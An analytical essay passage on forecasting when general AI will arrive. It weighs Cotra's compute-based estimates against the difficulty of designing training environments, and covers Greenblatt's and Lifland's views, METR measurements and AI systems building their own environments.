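Cotra's model already accounted for part of the difficulty of finding a good environment. Her three brain-based estimates differ in how long a model has to act before it gets a score for how well it did, which she calls the effective horizon length. A language model gets a score after every word, a StarCraft agent might get one after a ten-minute game, and evolution scores an animal after years, by whether it has reproduced. Each score counts as one data point, so training with long horizons takes far more computation. Her median estimate is about 10^32 FLOP for horizons of up to 17 minutes and about 10^37 for horizons of between 12 days and 32 years.

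The designer of an environment can often shorten the horizon. Cotra's example is making coffee, which involves walking to the kitchen, putting on a pot, waiting and pouring. A trainer can reward only the full cup or each step toward it. If good intermediate rewards turned a long-horizon task into a short-horizon one, they would save about five orders of magnitude, or almost 13 years at the rate above.

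Someone who thinks good intermediate rewards are hard to design can give more weight to long horizons in Cotra's model. But a long horizon only increases the computation that training needs. If a narrow system scores as well as a general one, or training gets stuck at a local optimum, cheaper computation may never solve the problem. The model can represent that possibility only through the 10% probability it sets aside for all six estimates being too low.

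### Can developers buy their way out?

In an online discussion, a researcher who had worked on language benchmarks called the caveat about data and environments the report's weakest part. He thought developers had been lucky with GPT-3 because people had already written an enormous amount of text for it to predict. If that approach stopped working, he thought, developers would have no obvious way to use more computation. He gave "the complete history of earth since life emerged" as an upper bound on what training might need, and wasn't sure anyone knew a better one.

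He also doubted that anyone could tell whether the existing text was enough. Some physics textbooks print exercise answers at the back, so a model that learned physics would predict those pages better. But researchers had no good test of whether a model had learned physics or something shallower.

Another participant replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another 10% on environments, enough to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years. The company would need to succeed at only one task important enough to transform the economy, rather than at everything people do.

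The researcher answered that this impression came from a biased sample. The datasets we know about are mostly ones that money could buy, such as translated sentences and labelled videos, because people made the easy ones first. A task that transforms the economy may need a kind of data that nobody knows how to commission. A third participant agreed that environments could be a major obstacle but still found Cotra's dates reasonable, since companies with plenty of computation would work on whatever was holding them back.

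Developers have since begun to spend heavily on environments, as the third participant expected, which shows that they can buy tasks in large numbers. The researcher's question of whether they can buy an easy path remains open, because 2,000 professionals will produce only plausible guesses if they don't know which features reward general intelligence.

Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that setting up the trial and error so that a system gets a huge number of tries at the key task might prove "prohibitively difficult". He still thought Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, partly because somebody might find a far more efficient method than brute-force training.

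### Three routes to general AI

The hypothesis would delay some ways of building general AI much more than others.

The hypothesis counts most against building general intelligence by repeating evolution. Even one run needs more computation than developers can get, and if paths are hard, they may need many runs. This hardly affects Cotra's forecast for the next few decades, because so little of it depends on repeating evolution. Even if that route never worked, her 78% chance by 2100 would fall by at most 10 points. More importantly, the evolution anchor is no longer a reliable upper limit, so her latest dates should move even later.

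Training a system from scratch in a designed world needs much less computation, but the developer has to find a suitable world. Suppose developers can properly test ten new designs a year. If one design in a hundred works, they will wait ten years on average, or a century if one in a thousand works. Faster computers would let them test more designs, and learning from failures could shorten the wait considerably. Still, someone who believes in hard paths should expect a delay of decades on this route.

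Hard paths should delay general intelligence least if developers pretrain on human text and then train on purpose-built tasks, since the text already contains the results of evolution and culture. The remaining delay depends on how well training on those tasks generalizes. If varied tasks produce an ability to handle unfamiliar work, the delay might be a few years or nothing. If every occupation needs its own environments, developers could automate many jobs without reaching general intelligence.

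Dwarkesh Patel suspects that developers are in the second situation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says he is confused by people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about the current expansion of reinforcement learning. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them in advance to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

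This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects such a learner within months, but it is weaker evidence about the next five or ten years. A company can earn money now from a model that can use Excel, so it might pay to train the model to do that even if it expected the training to be obsolete in two years. Companies also don't know which approach will work, so it makes sense for them to pay for both.

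### Combining two forecasts

Nobody knows whether paths are easy or hard, so a forecast should combine the two possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general AI has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if paths are easy and a 20% chance if they are hard. If h is the probability that they are hard, then

chance by that date = 0.6 × (1 − h) + 0.2 × h

Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should give general AI a 40% chance, rising to 52% if they give hard paths a probability of only one fifth. Each additional ten percentage points of probability on hard paths lowers the forecast by four points. In this example, the difference moves the median from after the date to before it.

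The gap between 60% and 20% matters as much as h. Suppose training on text has already gotten models past the worst obstacles, so that the chance is 60% if paths are easy and 50% if they are hard. The same two people would then forecast 55% and 58%. They could still disagree about how rare easy paths are in nature, but they would have almost no reason to disagree about the date.

Forecasters can also count hard paths twice. Cotra's forecast starts from brains and computer prices, which contain no information about how hard it is to find environments, so it makes sense to adjust it. But a forecast that extends the past improvement of AI systems already reflects this difficulty, because developers had to find better text, tasks and graders throughout that period. Forecasters who predict slower progress than the trend because of hard paths need a reason to think that environments will become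 harder to find than they were.

The hypothesis also makes the date less predictable, because progress may depend on a discovery that could come next year or in 40 years. One reader of Ngo's post asked anyone who worked out which features reward general intelligence not to "shout it from the rooftops", since publicity could bring powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Ngo thought there should be a high threshold for keeping quiet. He would withhold a trick that made it much easier to generate random environments, but saw no harm in discussing the general importance of multi-agent environments.

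### Are better environments already part of the trend?

By 2025 some people were citing environments as a reason to expect earlier dates. They argued that developers had greatly increased the computation used for reinforcement learning but had wasted much of it on poor tasks, so AI would improve unusually fast once developers had good ones.

Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He expects better environments to be an important cause of progress, but thinks they already were in late 2024 and 2025. He argues that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won advances. The people working on each advance expect it to push progress above the trend, but progress would have slowed without a supply of such advances. The next improvement in environments therefore helps keep progress on trend.

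Greenblatt argues that progress wouldn't necessarily speed up even if companies had only just started to take environments seriously, because the extra effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies have always moved people towards whatever looked most promising, and the trend already reflects this too. Progress would speed up only if environments turned out to be a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence of that.

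He doesn't rule out a sudden change. He counts perhaps two developments in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training deep neural networks at large scale, and possibly pretraining them to generate text. That suggests roughly one such break per decade, though he would accept one every seven years or every twenty. A breakthrough in making environments could be the next break. He also stresses that the existing trend is fast. Extending it from 2025 implied that AI systems would, within three years, complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

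The models of 2026 are a partial test of this argument. One commenter expected them to give the first reasonable picture of what reinforcement learning on long tasks could do, because the environments and computers for it were only beginning to appear in 2025. He did not expect a clear picture until 2027.

Even if progress stays on trend, that will not show how much the environments contributed, because Greenblatt would also expect progress to slow without them, and nobody can observe how the same year would have gone if developers had bought none. The comparison also depends on which years the trend includes. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above the earlier trend in 2025, so a trend that includes 2025 is steeper than one that ends before it.

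### AI systems that build environments

Another argument for earlier dates is that AI systems will build their own environments. Better systems would make better environments, which would train still better systems. Opinion about this general kind of feedback has shifted quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts were sceptical of short timelines in 2025, but began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

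Greenblatt accepts that such a loop could accelerate progress but expects it to build up gradually. AI systems will be able to help people make mediocre environments before they can make high-quality ones alone, and he assumed they were already doing this in 2025. He saw no reason to expect a threshold at which the effect would suddenly become large. A reader asked why he didn't give the loop more weight, since it looked like a plausible way for AI to improve itself.

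His rough estimate of when AI systems could do most of the work alone now looks cautious. He guessed that engineers need a few days to create a good new class of environment, so an AI system would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected this in about three years, or around 2028. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. Its limit at 80% reliability must be shorter. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the limit for AI systems at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.2 months. If it was three hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, it would reach 24 hours in spring 2027 at that rate. METR warns that it can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours with its present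 tasks, so we may not know when a system reaches 24.

A later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), also forecasts faster progress than before. Its author had expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to improve a decent amount faster, partly because AI systems have become more useful for AI research and so speed it up. This supports the general idea of a feedback loop, but it isn't evidence that systems building their own environments caused the change, because environments are only one of the things that AI research improves.

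Forethought argues that a shortage of data will not prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more computers. Software progress means getting the same abilities from less computation and less data, so it doesn't depend on the amount of data continuing to grow. Forethought concedes that it depends on better data. At present, people supply much of the quality by recording how experts work and by building environments in which a model has to reproduce human-written software. This may stop working when AI systems become more capable than the experts.

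If easy paths are rare, the main cost may be testing environments, and cheap labour would not remove it. Suppose one candidate in a thousand works, and each costs $1 million to design and $1 million to test in a training run. Finding a good one then costs $2 billion on average. AI systems that designed environments for nothing would only halve that, to $1 billion. To reduce it further, they would have to predict which candidates will fail, or choose candidates that succeed more often. If one in ten tested candidates worked, the cost would fall to $10 million. The feedback loop therefore depends both on how many environments AI systems can write and on whether they become better than people at judging which ones will work.

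Some environments are also slow, however well AI systems design them. One commenter gives the example of training an AI to be a startup's chief executive. The only way may be to let the system run a real company and wait several years for the result, and even then it would be hard to tell which decisions had been good. A market simulation would be much faster, but someone would have to understand markets well enough to make it accurate. Slow feedback is less of a problem in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer in seconds.

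### What a recent forecast assumes about data

Few forecasts state what they assume about environments, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does. It extends METR's measurements to predict when AI will fully automate an AI developer's coding work, adjusting for slower growth in computation and for AI systems that speed up research. The model doesn't represent data separately, so it implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

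Eli Lifland, one of its authors, thinks including data would probably make the dates a bit later, at least if developers can't fully rely on AI-generated data. With his settings, the model's median was late 2030, and he moved his own forecast to mid-2032. That shift of about a year and a half covers both data bottlenecks and possible mistakes in the model, so the part due to data is smaller. The project has revised its dates since December 2025, so the size of the adjustment is more useful here than the years.

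His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo is more skeptical of claims that AI is about to hit a limit, because so many of them have proved wrong over the last ten years. But he finds it especially plausible that AI is limited in its ability to learn continuously on the job and to learn from small amounts of data. Progress on either would also reduce the number of environments developers have to build.

Lifland's median moved only slightly, but his forecast has a very long tail. He gives a 10% chance to dates before mid-2027 and another 10% to dates after 2085, a cutoff he moved back from the model's 2062. If text and built tasks run out before they produce general ability, and developers then have to search for an environment that rewards it, the true date could easily lie in that tail.
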